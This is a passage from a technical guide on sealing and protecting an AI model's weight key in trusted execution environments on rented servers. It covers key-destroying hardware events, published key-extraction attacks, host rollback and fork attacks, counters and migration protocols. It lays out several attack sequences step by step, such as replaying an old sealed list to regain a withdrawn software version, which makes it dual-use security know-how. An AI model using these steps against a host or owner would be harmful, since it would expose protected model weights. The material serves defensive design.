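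| TEE memory or sealing keys, on a host the owner no longer trusts | Assume that the current weights have leaked, and send that host no new keys |
| The chip's root secret | Move the service to other hardware, because resealing on this chip no longer protects anything |

### Events that change the root

Version numbers can't help if the secret underneath them changes. On an Intel server, this can happen even though the processor stays the same.

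In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain that a program has to get the same sealing key on every processor in a machine, because the operating system may move it from one to another. The processors therefore can't use their own fused secrets as the root. Instead, they agree on random platform keys when the machine is first set up. Each processor encrypts a copy under its fused secret, and the BIOS stores the encrypted copies, called key blobs, in flash memory on the motherboard.

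Registration sends an encrypted copy of the platform keys to the registration service, which Intel usually runs. Intel says a platform key alone isn't enough to unseal data, because sealing keys also depend on a second value unique to that installation.

A user called brenzi reported on Intel's forum that a program could no longer open its sealed data after a cloud provider replaced a single-processor server's damaged motherboard and kept the processor. The program had sealed important data to its signer identity, and trying to unseal it now returned SGX_ERROR_MAC_MISMATCH. According to the reply, even a server with one Xeon Scalable processor uses random platform keys. Without a backup of the old board's key blobs, the data could not be recovered.

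Intel describes most of the events that keep or destroy these keys:

| Event on an Intel server | Do the old sealing keys survive? |
|---|---|
| The provider moves the same processors to different sockets | Yes |
| The provider removes one of two processors | Yes |
| It replaces one of two processors, with the "Add Package" option on | Yes, but SGX stays off until the registration service approves the new processor |
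| It does the same with "Add Package" off | No, the BIOS has new platform keys made automatically |
| It replaces the only processor | No, since no remaining processor can decrypt the key blobs |
| It replaces the motherboard | No, unless it can restore the key blobs |
| It performs an SGX factory reset | No, the reset deletes the key blobs |
| It switches to another registration service | No, this requires new platform keys |
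| It changes the owner epoch | Not until it restores the old value |

Every failure produces the same error in the program, a tag mismatch on the sealed copy. The platform provisioning ID (PPID) helps identify the cause, because it derives from the platform keys and doesn't change with the microcode version. The owner should record host A's PPID when the program seals the weight key. If the PPID is different after a failure, the machine has new platform keys. If it's the same, a changed owner epoch or a setting in the program is more likely.

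The factory reset is the easiest of these to do by accident. Support staff suggest it to fix registration errors, and at least one BIOS update for a common server leaves SGX disabled until an administrator performs a reset. The owner should ask the provider to treat the reset as destructive to data and to check with the owner before performing one.

The provider can also store a copy of the key blobs elsewhere. Intel's *SGX Registration Package Info* explains that the BIOS makes them available to software for this purpose when they are new or have changed. Only the same processors can decrypt them. The forum reply to brenzi warns that restoring the key blobs may not be enough, because other inputs such as the owner epoch may have changed too.

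Such backups make a factory reset less reliable for erasing data. Fedora Project recommends a reset when a machine gets a new owner, and a model owner who stops renting host A might ask for one to make the sealed copy useless. The reset protects against the next customer, but a provider that secretly kept the key blobs might be able to restore them later.

On AMD machines, the root secret is in the processor, so replacing the motherboard shouldn't change the VCEK, but replacing the processor will. Cocoon and Loose SEAL get their TDX sealing keys from SGX, so a factory reset breaks those keys too.

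### Keys that researchers have extracted

Researchers have extracted secrets from SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX. Foreshadow (2018), SGAxe (2020) and ÆPIC Leak (2022) exploited flaws in Intel processors through software. On AMD processors, Buhren and colleagues (2021) needed physical access, while Shen and Qin needed only software. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacked the memory bus in 2025. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* discusses Mark Ermolov's claim that he extracted root keys from an Intel processor.

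| Case | What the researchers recovered | Platform | Could a patch restore the seal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Sealing and attestation keys | Early SGX processors | Yes, for newly sealed data |
| *SGAxe* | The sealing key of Intel's attestation enclave | SGX | Yes, for newly sealed data |
| Buhren and colleagues | Seeds of endorsement keys | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | No, on a chip whose seed has leaked |
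| ÆPIC Leak | Sealing and attestation keys | SGX on Ice Lake processors | Yes, for newly sealed data |
| Ermolov's claim | Root provisioning and root sealing keys | SGX processors no longer supported | No, on a chip whose keys have leaked |
| Battering RAM | Secrets in protected memory | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | No |
| WireTap | An attestation key | SGX servers with DDR4 memory | No |
| TEE.fail | The key that certifies a platform's attestations | TDX with DDR5 memory | No |
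| Shen and Qin | The VCEK root seed | AMD EPYC Milan | No, on a chip whose seed has leaked |

The attack in *SGAxe* extracted the sealing key from a genuine production enclave that had all of Intel's countermeasures. That key protected the machine's attestation key, so the attackers could obtain the attestation key too. They could also change sealed data and reseal it without the enclave detecting the change. The program on host A should therefore check the weight key against the owner's signed hash after a platform patch as well.

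Installing a patch doesn't protect a secret that has already leaked. In 2022, researchers used ÆPIC Leak to recover the master secret that every Secret Network node seals, and one vulnerable machine was enough to make private data from the whole network readable. Similarly, patching 199 of two hundred hosts doesn't protect the weight key if an attacker controls the unpatched one.

The memory-bus attacks need someone to install a device in the machine. AMD and Intel treat such attacks as out of scope for their TEEs, but the provider that runs host A has the physical access they require. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fixing Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changes to the memory encryption hardware, and that waiting for a robust fix isn't realistic as of 2026. SGX on consumer processors used memory encryption that resisted these attacks, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance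 reasons. Until new hardware arrives, the owner has to rely on the provider's locks, cameras and staff.

Ermolov's claim concerns the root keys of SGX, including the one for sealing. Mithril Security sees no practical damage because the affected processors have reached end of life. It sells confidential computing products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but an owner who rents current servers is unlikely to encounter these processors.

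Shen and Qin's attack matters more here because it needs only the control over software and firmware that a hostile host already has, not physical access. They recovered the root seed of a Milan processor and could forge attestation reports for any firmware version. A forged report can show version 29 on an unpatched machine, so on Milan the attestation in step 3 can't prove to the owner that a hostile provider applied the patch.

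The paper is about attestation, but its result probably extends to sealing. The sealing key derives from the VCEK, which derives from the root seed. The other inputs aren't secret, so someone with the seed could presumably calculate host A's sealing keys for every version, and resealing wouldn't help.

Shen and Qin propose protecting the fuses against later changes, which needs new hardware. They also consider making the VCEK depend on the firmware's exact contents, but patched firmware could then no longer derive the older keys, so a sealed copy wouldn't survive a firmware update. For now, an owner who doesn't trust the provider should avoid sealing the weight key on Milan machines and choose a later generation, on which the researchers haven't demonstrated the attack.

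An attacker with a leaked attestation key, as in WireTap and TEE.fail, can pretend to be a patched machine running version 5 and get the weight key from the owner's key service, although the leaked key can't open the sealed copy. A user called Elod asked Intel's forum what a provider should do after such a leak (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). On a server with random platform keys, a factory reset should produce a new certification key, because that key is derived from the platform keys. But the reset makes every sealed copy on the machine unreadable, and verifiers will keep accepting the leaked key until Intel revokes its certificate. The owner should therefore remove the old PPID from the key service's list before the provider resets the machine, and deliver the weight key again only after the provider has inspected the hardware and registered the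 new platform keys.

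## Keeping the host from replaying old sealed data

An old sealed copy still opens because its tag shows only that nobody has altered it, not that it is the latest. While running, the program can keep a hash of its latest copy in memory and notice if the disk returns anything else. The host can get around this by crashing the machine first, which wipes the memory. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) call this an offline rollback attack in *ROLLBACCINE* and point out that the restarted program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

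The host can also start the program twice and give both instances the same sealed copy. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) calls it a fork attack when two instances run with inconsistent states, and *Chiron* (2018) notes that SGX does not prevent a host from starting several copies of an enclave. A program that only checks at startup whether its sealed copy is the latest will catch a replay of an older copy but miss a duplicate instance, because the two instances can both start from the latest copy.

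### What a replay can undo

The damage depends on what the program has sealed:

| Sealed data | What the host gains by restoring an older copy |
|---|---|
| A weight key that never changes | Almost nothing, since both copies contain the same key |
| A weight key that the owner has replaced | The program can serve the old model again, if the host kept its weight file |
| A list of approved software versions | A withdrawn version can get the weight key again |
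| A customer's access rights, since cancelled | The customer can use the model again |
| The number of requests left under a licence | The used requests become available again |

The list of approved versions is the most dangerous of these for the weights. Suppose host A runs the small enclave described earlier, which holds the weight key and releases it only to confidential VMs on an approved list. The enclave seals the key and the list together. Version 4 of the serving VM turns out to have a flaw that exposes its memory, and the following happens:

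1. The owner signs a new list that approves only version 5. The enclave checks the signature, seals the key with the new list and confirms the change.
2. The host, which has kept the previous sealed copy, stops the enclave and puts that copy back.
3. The enclave restarts and opens the copy. The tag matches and the owner's signature on the old list is genuine, so the enclave accepts version 4 again.
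4. The host starts version 4, which presents a valid attestation, and the enclave sends it the weight key.
5. The host uses the flaw to read the key from version 4's memory and decrypts the 800 GB file.

The enclave has no flaw here, and version 4 has no sealed copy of its own. Building the list into the enclave's code wouldn't help, because the host could still start the old enclave with its old sealed copy.

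### A counter sealed with the data

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. The enclave includes the counter's value *c* in what it seals:

sealed copy = Enc(*K*s, *K*w ‖ approved list ‖ *c*)

Suppose the old copy contains the value 6. When the new list arrives, the enclave raises the counter to 7 and seals the new list with that value. After a restart, the enclave opens whatever copy the host supplies and compares the value inside with the counter. If the host supplies the old copy, the enclave rejects it because 6 does not match 7.

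A program can protect many files with one counter. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that several earlier systems use. They hash each file, hash those hashes together, add the counter value, then hash and sign the result.

Early SGX machines let each enclave use up to 256 counters. Alder and colleagues explain that each counter's identifier includes a random value, so the host can't delete a counter and create a lower one with the same identifier. But the counters were slow, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports only 13 increments a second.

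Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compare them with three alternatives:

| Counter | Time to write | Time to read | Writes before it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter on early machines | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million |
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| RPMB | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | About 4.3 billion |
| ROTE with four servers | 1–3 ms | About 15 ms | No limit |

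RPMB (Replay Protected Memory Block) is a protected area in some flash memory chips. ROTE keeps counters on a group of machines.

The speed hardly matters for a list that changes once a week, but a program that incremented a TPM counter every second could wear it out in three and a half days.

The host carries every message between the TPM and the enclave, so the enclave has to check that each reply comes from the TPM the owner registered and that it answers the current request. Otherwise the host could return an old counter value along with the old sealed copy.

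If a virtual TPM saves its counters to the host's disk, the host can restore old copies of the TPM's state and the sealed data together. The counter suggested earlier for signed TPM policies therefore needs a physical TPM, or a virtual one whose state is protected against replay.

### Catching a second instance

Two instances that start from the same current copy both read 7 from the counter, so both continue. Neither can detect the other through the counter until one of them changes it. If the first instance raises the counter to 8, the second still expects 7. When the second then increments the counter, it gets 9 instead of 8 and should stop.

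Suppose a licence allows a million requests a month. If the enclave incremented a TPM counter for each request, it could handle only about 40 a second and would wear the counter out within weeks. It can instead reserve requests in blocks of 1,000, incrementing the counter and sealing the reduced allowance before it serves each block. That takes 1,000 increments a month, so even a TPM that wears out after 300,000 writes would last 25 years. A crash can lose up to 1,000 requests, and the host can't get them back by restarting the enclave.

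A lease is more suitable for limiting how many instances may run. It is short-term permission to run that each instance must renew. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, use TEEs to enforce leases and detect rollback separately. The instances need a clock that the host can't slow down, or an expired lease would appear valid.

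Running duplicate instances doesn't by itself reveal the weight key. The owner needs to stop them only if the service must enforce a limit, or if two instances could change the same data in conflicting ways.

### Counters in other machines' memory

ROTE, published in 2017, replaces the hardware counter with a group of enclaves on different machines. The enclaves keep the counters in memory, so there's no flash memory to wear out. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that ROTE reads and writes counters through a majority of the group. For the list on host A, a simplified version would work like this:

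1. The owner sets up ROTE enclaves on four machines, one of them host A.
2. When a new list arrives, the enclave that holds the weight key asks the group to raise its counter from 6 to 7.
3. At least three of the four record the new value in memory and confirm it.
4. The enclave seals the new list with the value 7.
5. After a restart, it asks the group again and waits for three answers. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one answer includes the latest value.

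The protection fails if all the machines lose their memory at once. A provider that runs all four can cause this by restarting them together, which erases the counter. The machines should therefore belong to different providers, though the longer network distance will add to the 1–3 ms write time.

*Trust Management as a Service* also describes ROTE's protection as less robust than that of SGX's hardware counters. The paper's own service, PALÆMON, stores the latest hashes for many programs in an encrypted database and protects that database with a hardware counter, so the programs often need no counters of their own.

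*ReplicaTEE* (2018) points out two other limits of ROTE. An administrator has to fix the group's membership in advance, and the program has to run on one of the group's machines. An owner who regularly adds and replaces hosts would find this awkward.

### A record that can only grow

Nimble, published in 2023, has a way to replace members of its group. Its TEEs maintain ledgers, each of which is a chain of hashes. When the enclave on host A seals a new copy, it adds the copy's hash *d* to its ledger:

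new head = H(old head ‖ *d*)

A majority of the TEEs sign the new head. After a restart, the enclave sends a fresh random number with its request for the latest entry and checks that the signed reply includes it. It then hashes the sealed copy and compares the result with the entry. Since the ledger records the copy's content rather than just a number, two different copies can't both pass as the latest.

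Signing and replicating every entry takes time. When Chu and colleagues tested Nimble with HDFS, a distributed file system, throughput for creating or changing files fell to fewer than 100 operations a second if each change had its own ledger entry. Batching changes is faster, but the host can roll back any that haven't reached the ledger yet. Neither the low throughput nor the rollback risk is a problem for a list that changes a few times a month.

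*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) relies on the service's clients, rather than a group of TEEs, to keep track of the latest state. In the running example, the owner's key service could store the number of the last list that host A confirmed.

Most of these systems detect a replay but can't undo it. If the host deletes the latest copy and offers an old one, the program stops, and the owner has to supply the data again.

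ROLLBACCINE can also recover the missing data. It works beneath the file system and sends each disk write to a backup machine, so applications need no changes. It waits for the backup only when an application requires a write to survive a crash, and copies other writes in the background. On the same HDFS write operations, it was 208 times as fast as Nimble without batching. It added at most 19% overhead in most tests, but cut throughput by 71% in a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk.

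Recovery involves reading the whole disk. In Chu and colleagues' test, this took about 395 seconds for a 600 GB disk, so an 800 GB disk would take about nine minutes at the same speed. The owner should put the sealed copy and the list on a small protected disk and leave the weights, which don't change, on an ordinary one.

If version 5 fails, the owner may need to approve version 4 again, which a simple counter can't distinguish from an attack. Burke and colleagues built Rebound to allow such rollbacks safely. It authorises each rollback under a policy, records who requested it and includes the decision in the next sealed state. An old catalogue of releases therefore can't bring back a version that the owner has since removed. In tests with software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones.

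An owner with a single list can take the simpler step of signing a new list that approves version 4 again and sealing it under the next counter value. The software goes back to an older version, but the list and the counter still move forward.

### If the machine crashes halfway

The enclave has to change both the counter and the disk, and the host can cut the power between the two changes. Either order causes a problem:

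| Order | State after the crash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the counter, then write the new copy | The counter is at 7, but the disk has only copy 6 | The enclave refuses the only copy, and the data is lost |
| Write the new copy, then raise the counter | The counter is at 6, and the disk has copies 6 and 7 | The host can supply copy 6, and the enclave accepts the old list |

If the owner's key service still has the weight key, losing the sealed data causes only an outage. The enclave can avoid the outage by writing the new copy before moving the counter and keeping the old copy until the counter has moved. It must then wait for the counter to move before notifying the owner that version 4 has lost its approval.

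Writing first also allows a less obvious attack:

1. The counter is at 6. The enclave reseals the old list after a microcode patch, writes a copy marked 7, and the host crashes it before the counter moves.
2. The host restarts the enclave with copy 6. The owner sends the new list, and the enclave writes another copy marked 7, raises the counter and confirms the change.
3. The host restarts the enclave with the first copy marked 7. The number matches the counter, and version 4 is acceptable again.

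The enclave can avoid this by storing the hash of the current copy in protected memory, as Nimble does in its ledger. A new copy then becomes valid only when its hash replaces the old one, so a copy left over from a crash never becomes valid. The owner can also number the signed lists and use that number as the counter value. The enclave refuses any list numbered below the counter and raises the counter when it finds a list with a higher number. Ordinary resealing doesn't affect the counter, and no two lists share a number.

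CRISP favours safety over availability. It writes its data before raising the counter, and if a crash leaves the two mismatched, the program won't restart until the operator restores or removes the saved state. To improve speed, CRISP can use one counter increment for several updates. A program can then have CRISP wait for the counter to catch up before the program acts on an update. Rebound treats an update as complete only once the counter has increased, and its recovery procedure rejects data from unfinished updates. ROLLBACCINE can get missing writes from its backup.

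### Which counters exist now

None of the three server platforms has a built-in counter that the program can rely on:

| Platform | Built-in counter | What the owner can use |
|---|---|---|
| SGX on servers | None | A physical TPM or an outside service |
| SEV-SNP | None | The same |
| TDX | None | The same |

The old SGX counters relied on a separate management processor in client computers. Intel says that servers lack the enclave that provided the counters, and that it removed the counter service from Linux on all machines with version 2.9 of its SDK. Windows 10 computers still had the service in August 2021. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* says that some cloud providers use a TPM instead. Burke and colleagues say that TDX and AMD's SEV have no trusted counters, and suggest using a TPM, an HSM or a counter service.

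Small devices may get better support for replay protection first. Wilde and colleagues also built it into their RISC-V firmware, where it takes about 160 lines of code and adds less than 1.5% overhead, but a rented GPU server can't use it.

Before paying for a counter, the owner should ask the provider whether the VM can reach a physical TPM and what happens to the TPM's counters when the provider replaces the motherboard. A counter in the machine also stays behind when the service moves to host B. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) addresses this problem.

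### What to keep out of the sealed copy

Before sealing a value, the owner should consider what would happen if the host restored the most harmful value the program has ever sealed. If the result would be acceptable, as it is for a weight key that never changes, sealing is enough. If an old value would give back access the owner has withdrawn, the program shouldn't rely on the sealed copy alone.

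A counter doesn't stop the host from withholding the new list. The enclave then can't detect that a new list exists, and the counter stays at 6. The owner will notice that no confirmation arrives, but can't make the enclave stop using the old list.

If a withdrawal has to take effect immediately, the enclave should ask for the current list each time a VM requests the weight key:

1. The enclave sends a fresh random number to the owner's list service.
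2. The service signs the current list together with that number.
3. The enclave checks the signature and the number, then looks for the VM's measurement on the list.
4. If the measurement is there, the enclave releases the weight key. If it isn't, or no reply arrives, the enclave refuses.

Restarting the model then depends on the network again. But the list service doesn't need the weight key, so the owner can run the service in several places without storing more copies of the key. If the owner can't accept depending on the network, the next best choice is a sealed list with a counter, and the owner should stop sending new weights to any host that fails to confirm a new list.

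## Moving the key to another host

When the service moves, the provider can copy the 800 GB weight file and the sealed copy of its key to host B. The file works there as it did on host A. The sealed copy doesn't, because host B's processor derives a different sealing key. Host B has to get the weight key from somewhere that can already read it, which depends on what has happened to host A:

| Case | What still has the weight key | How host B gets it |
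|---|---|---|
| Live move: the TEE keeps running while the host transfers its memory | The program's memory | With the rest of the memory |
| Planned cold move: the program stops on host A and starts on host B | Host A, through its sealed copy, and the owner's key service | From either of them |
| Loss of host A | The key service | From the key service |

A live move can cause an outage weeks later, because the program arrives on host B with the weight key in memory but no sealed copy that it can open after a restart.

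### Moving an SGX enclave

*Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud* (2017) showed how to move an enclave's memory between machines without new hardware, but it did not cover sealed data or counters. Alder and colleagues added support for both with a Migration Library inside each program that may move and one Migration Enclave on each machine.

The library generates a random 128-bit key, here called *K*m, and uses it instead of the sealing key to encrypt the program's data. It then seals only *K*m under the machine's own sealing key. With *K*A and *K*B as the sealing keys of the two hosts, the disks hold:

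- on host A: Enc(*K*A, *K*m) and Enc(*K*m, data)
- on host B: Enc(*K*B, *K*m) and Enc(*K*m, data)

Only the first item changes in a move, as with the weight key and the weight file. For the program on host A, the move goes like this:

1. The application tells the library that it is moving to host B.
2. The library uses local attestation to set up an encrypted channel to host A's Migration Enclave.
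3. The library sets a flag in its stored data that makes it refuse to run again. It also deletes the program's counters on host A and waits for the platform to confirm the deletion.
4. It sends *K*m and the last counter values to the Migration Enclave.
5. The Migration Enclaves on the two hosts attest to each other. Each requires the other to have the same measurement as itself and to prove, with a key or certificate from the provider, that it belongs to the same provider.
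6. Host A's Migration Enclave sends the data to host B along with the program's measurement. Host B's Migration Enclave gives the data only to an enclave with exactly that measurement, and keeps it until one starts.
7. The library on host B seals *K*m under the new sealing key and confirms the move. Host A's Migration Enclave then deletes its copy.

If something fails on the way, the data stays in host A's Migration Enclave until the move succeeds or the operator chooses another destination.

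The counters need special treatment because a new one on host B starts at zero. Suppose the program simply began again there. It would seal its approved list with the value 1, and the host could then replace that copy with an old one from host A that also contains a 1. The library prevents this by storing an offset:

effective value = offset + hardware counter

If the counter on host A was at 7, the offset on host B is 7 and the next increment gives 8. Raising the new counter step by step would have the same effect, but reaching 100,000 at 100 ms per increment would take almost three hours.

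Deleting the counters stops the old program even if the host gets around the flag in step 3 by restoring an earlier version of the library's stored data in which the flag is off. The restored data refers to counters that no longer exist, so the program gets an error when it tries to use them. Deleting counters also lets the program return to host A later with new ones, whereas a permanent flag would make a legitimate return look like an attack.

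This protection doesn't help with the weight key, because a program that only needs that key doesn't need to check a counter. The host can restore the old data on host A, start the program and have it unseal the key as before. Current SGX servers don't have these counters anyway. On such a server, the protocol copies the key safely to host B but doesn't remove it from host A. Alder and colleagues note that a program using ROTE, the group of counter enclaves described earlier, wouldn't have to move its counters but would still have to move the keys that identify it to the group.

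In 1,000 test moves, the protocol added an average of 0.47 seconds to each VM move. By comparison, copying the 800 GB weight file over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes about 11 minutes. Incrementing a counter through the library took 12.3% longer than incrementing it directly, while reading one took about the same time either way. Sealing was slightly faster than with Intel's function because the library already had *K*m in memory and didn't need to run EGETKEY.

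The more serious problem for the owner is losing control over the destination. The provider sets up the Migration Enclaves and decides which machines belong to the pool. It can't send the weight key to its own program, because step 6 requires the same measurement, but it can choose a machine with a flaw it knows how to exploit. Alder and colleagues leave rules about the destination, such as a permitted region, to future work. An owner who uses this design should therefore supply a Migration Enclave that also checks the destination's patch level. The code is short enough to review, with 217 lines for the Migration Enclave and 940 for the library.

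The same-measurement rule also prevents a program from changing version during the move. The owner has to update the program to version 5 on host A first, or move version 4 and update it on host B.

An owner who is moving only one program may not need any of this. The exchange that passes the weight key from version 4 to version 5 on one machine also works between two machines if the programs replace their local reports with attestations that other machines can verify.

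### AMD's migration agent

On an AMD machine, a sealing key derived from the VCEK can't move to another host, because the VCEK belongs to one chip. AMD's firmware specification lets a VM move with its secrets through a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that handles those secrets. The VM being moved can derive its sealing keys from the VMRK, the root key that otherwise changes at every launch, and the agent transfers the VMRK to the new host.

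In outline, a move from host A to host B has these steps:

1. The owner allows a migration agent in the VM's policy. The host starts the agent and names it when it launches the VM.
2. The firmware on host A records the link and shows the agent's identifier in the VM's attestation reports.
3. For the move, the agent asks the firmware to export the VM's protected state, which includes the VMRK.
4. The agent attests to its counterpart on host B and sends the state over an encrypted channel. The hypervisor transfers the VM's memory in encrypted form.
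5. The agent on host B has the firmware there import the state, and the VM continues.

A request with root_key_select set to 1 should then return the same key on host B, if the other inputs match and host B's firmware is new enough for the requested TCB version. The sealed copy can therefore move as an ordinary file. An agent can also supply a saved VMRK when a VM launches, which would cover a planned cold move or the loss of host A. To cover the loss of host A, the agent has to keep the VMRK somewhere that survives it, which makes the agent a key service itself.

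The agent can receive everything the VM has, including the weight key in its memory. It could also calculate the VM's sealing keys from the VMRK, since the other inputs aren't secret. Whoever writes or approves the agent can therefore get the weight key, even if the owner has carefully chosen the identity the seal depends on. The VM's report includes the agent's identifier, but that doesn't establish what the agent is, so the owner's verifier has to get the agent's own attestation report, match the identifiers in the two reports and check the agent's measurement.

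AMD's specification defines the firmware's part of this procedure, but the provider's hypervisor must also use these commands, and somebody has to write a migration agent. Neither the specification nor the Linux kernel's documentation for SEV guests names a cloud or kernel release that supports the whole procedure, so the owner shouldn't plan around it without a commitment from the provider. An owner who doesn't want the VM to move should forbid migration agents in the policy.

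A sealing key that depends on the VLEK might work on both hosts without an agent, but with the weaker protection described earlier.

### Moving a TDX confidential VM

Intel's TD migration specification (2025) describes two kinds of move. In a live migration, the TD runs during most of the transfer and pauses so briefly that its network connections normally survive. In a cold migration, the TD is suspended throughout and may lose its connections. Both transfer the TD's memory, including the weight key, and both need host A and host B to be running. The specification doesn't support saving a TD as a snapshot and loading it on another machine later, so migration can't recover the key after host A is lost.

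A special TD on each host, the Migration TD, decides whether the move may happen. The steps are:

1. The provider creates the TD on host A with an attribute called MIGRATABLE switched on. It attaches a Migration TD, or records which one it will attach, before the module completes the TD's measurement.
2. Host B prepares an empty TD and attaches a Migration TD of its own.
3. The two Migration TDs exchange quotes, set up an encrypted channel and check that the move complies with their migration policies.
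4. The TDX module on each host generates a random 256-bit key. The Migration TDs exchange these keys and give them to the modules.
5. Host A's module encrypts the TD's memory for the transfer. If the TD changes a page that has already gone, the module makes the host send it again.
6. The host pauses the TD, and the module exports the remaining processor state.
7. Host A's module issues a start token and stops allowing the TD to run there. Once host B's module has accepted the token and committed the move, the TD can run on host B.

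The token prevents the provider from running two copies of the TD. If the move fails before host A's module issues the token, the TD can continue on host A. If it fails later, the TD can continue there only after host B's module issues an abort token, which shows that the TD won't run on host B. Intel warns that a Migration TD must never send the same key to two destinations, because the host might then be able to move one TD to both.

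After the move, the provider can still start a new TD on host A with the same software and the old sealed copy. The protocol controls only the instance that moved, and host A can still derive its own sealing keys.

Moving a TD also disrupts a model more than a web server. If the TD uses TDX Connect, Intel's method for connecting devices such as GPUs directly to a TD's protected memory, the host has to detach those devices before it pauses the TD. The weights in GPU memory don't move with the TD, so the program on host B has to load all 800 GB into new GPUs.

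### Who controls the destination

The Migration TD handles the keys that protect the TD's memory during the transfer. A malicious Migration TD could leak these keys to the host, which could then decrypt the memory and find the weight key. Anyone can write a Migration TD, and TDX doesn't enforce a particular policy, so the owner has to find out what the provider's version allows.

The host can attach a Migration TD without the TD's agreement, but the attachment is visible in attestation because the TD's report contains SERVTD_HASH, a hash that covers the Migration TD's identity. Intel explains that host B's module recalculates this hash during the move instead of accepting host A's value, so a malicious Migration TD can't hide its identity. The owner's verifier should compare the hash with an approved value before releasing the weight key. If the owner doesn't want to allow moves, the verifier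 can refuse any TD whose MIGRATABLE attribute is on.

According to Intel's migration specification, a TD doesn't have to attest again after it moves. Its first attestation identifies the Migration TD, whose policy is supposed to keep the migrated TD on acceptable machines. The migrated TD's security therefore depends on every machine the policy permits. If the Migration TD loads its policy from a configuration file after it starts, it has to record the file in one of its RTMRs. Otherwise the provider could change the policy without changing the hash.

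A November draft (Intel, 2025) replaces the Migration TD with an extension of the TDX module. The host supplies a hash of the migration policy when it creates the TD, and the attestation includes this hash. If the host later presents a different policy, the module returns TDX_MIG_POLICY_HASH_MISMATCH. Under this design, the owner would have to approve a policy, and Intel would supply the program that enforces it. Nobody can change the policy during the TD's life, so if researchers find a flaw in firmware that the policy accepts, the owner has to start a new TD with a stricter policy.

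The Migration TD is still part of Intel's plans. The TD migration interface reference that Intel (2026) published in June still includes the data types for attaching one. The owner should ask which of the two designs the provider uses, because the verifier has to check different values for each.

### Why the TDX seal breaks later

Intel's May 2026 specification says plainly that TDX sealing keys belong to one platform and can't migrate. The same request returns a different key after a move. A TD isn't directly informed that it has moved, so the program may not notice until it restarts:

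| When | What happens | State of the weight key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The program on host A seals the weight key | In memory and in a usable sealed copy |
| 10 April | The provider moves the TD to host B | In memory, but the sealed copy no longer opens |
| 2 June | Host B restarts | Lost from memory, and the sealed copy still doesn't open |

On 2 June, TDG.MR.KEY.GET succeeds but the tag on the sealed copy doesn't match, which looks like tampering in the log. Nobody changed anything that day, and the provider may have scrapped host A weeks earlier. If the key service is working, one request to it is enough to get the program running again. Data that the program sealed and stored nowhere else can't be recovered.

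Intel provides two switches to reduce this risk:

| SEALING, set by the host | ENABLE_HW_KEYS, set by the TD | Can the TD get a sealing key? |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | Yes |
| Off | 0 | No |
| Off | 1 | Yes |

The host sets SEALING when it creates the TD, and Intel describes it as on by default. A provider that plans to move TDs can leave it off, so that a program fails at its first sealing request instead of months later. Developers who understand the consequences can have the TD set ENABLE_HW_KEYS to 1 and use sealing keys anyway, but neither setting makes a key portable to another host.

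The owner can use the default setting safely if the program tests its seal regularly. For example, the program could derive the sealing key again every hour and try to open its sealed copy of the weight key. If this fails while the weight key is still in memory, the program can seal the weight key again for the new host. The test needs a policy based on values that stay the same while the TD runs, so it doesn't suit a program that extends an RTMR to block later access to its key.

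If the program automatically reseals the key on any host, the provider gains some control over which machines can unlock the weights, because each move leaves behind another machine that can. Before sealing the key on an unfamiliar host, the program should send the owner a new attestation and ask for approval. Until the owner approves, it can keep serving the model from memory.

A key obtained from an SGX enclave can't be recovered after a move either. Loose SEAL's platform check still succeeds because both sides now run on host B, but the resulting key can't decrypt the copy made before the move.

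### Sealing the key or fetching it at every start

All these protocols are meant to move a key that sealing was designed to keep on one host. The alternative is to store no key on the host and fetch the weight key from a key service at every start. Starting on host B then works the same way as restarting on host A.

The owner can run the key service on its own machines or in TEEs. A service in TEEs can derive keys instead of storing one for every application:

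application key = KDF(root secret, application identity)

The owner encrypts the weight key under the application key and stores the result with the weight file. Any approved host can fetch the application key and decrypt the weight key, so no host needs its own sealed copy. dstack, an open-source system for running applications in confidential VMs, has a key service that works similarly.

*Loose SEAL* suggests extending its enclave to several machines by keeping a register of accepted platforms. In the discussion, a reader objected that deriving keys for other machines soon turns the design into a general key service. One of the developers agreed and pointed to a key service in dstack that uses Loose SEAL to derive its keys. The key servers also have to survive restarts, so sealing remains useful on a few of them even if the model's hosts no longer need it.

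The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | Sealed copy on each host | Owner's key service | Key service in TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a host restart without the network? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the owner refuse the next start? | No | Yes | If the owner controls its approvals |
| What happens when a host dies? | Its sealed copy is lost | Nothing is lost | Nothing is lost |
| What would lock out every host? | Loss of all sealed copies and the owner's spare key | Loss of the owner's key | Loss of the root secret |
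| Who could release the key wrongly? | Whoever can get code past the seal | Whoever controls the service's list | Whoever controls the service's code or its approvals |

Fetching the key adds almost nothing to start-up time, because loading the weights takes far longer. But one failure of the key service can affect every host. A key service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If 1,000 restarts fall at random times, about one will happen during an outage. However, a power cut may restart every host at once and take down the key service too, especially if it runs in the same building. Two copies in different places, each with the same reliability, would both be down at once for about half a minute a year if their failures were independent.

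The owner should also check for circular dependencies. If the key service needs a database whose disk key comes from the key service, neither will start after a full shutdown.

In return, the owner can decide whether each instance gets the key when it starts. By changing one list, the owner can withdraw version 4, refuse a cloud region or end a contract, although instances that are already running keep the key.

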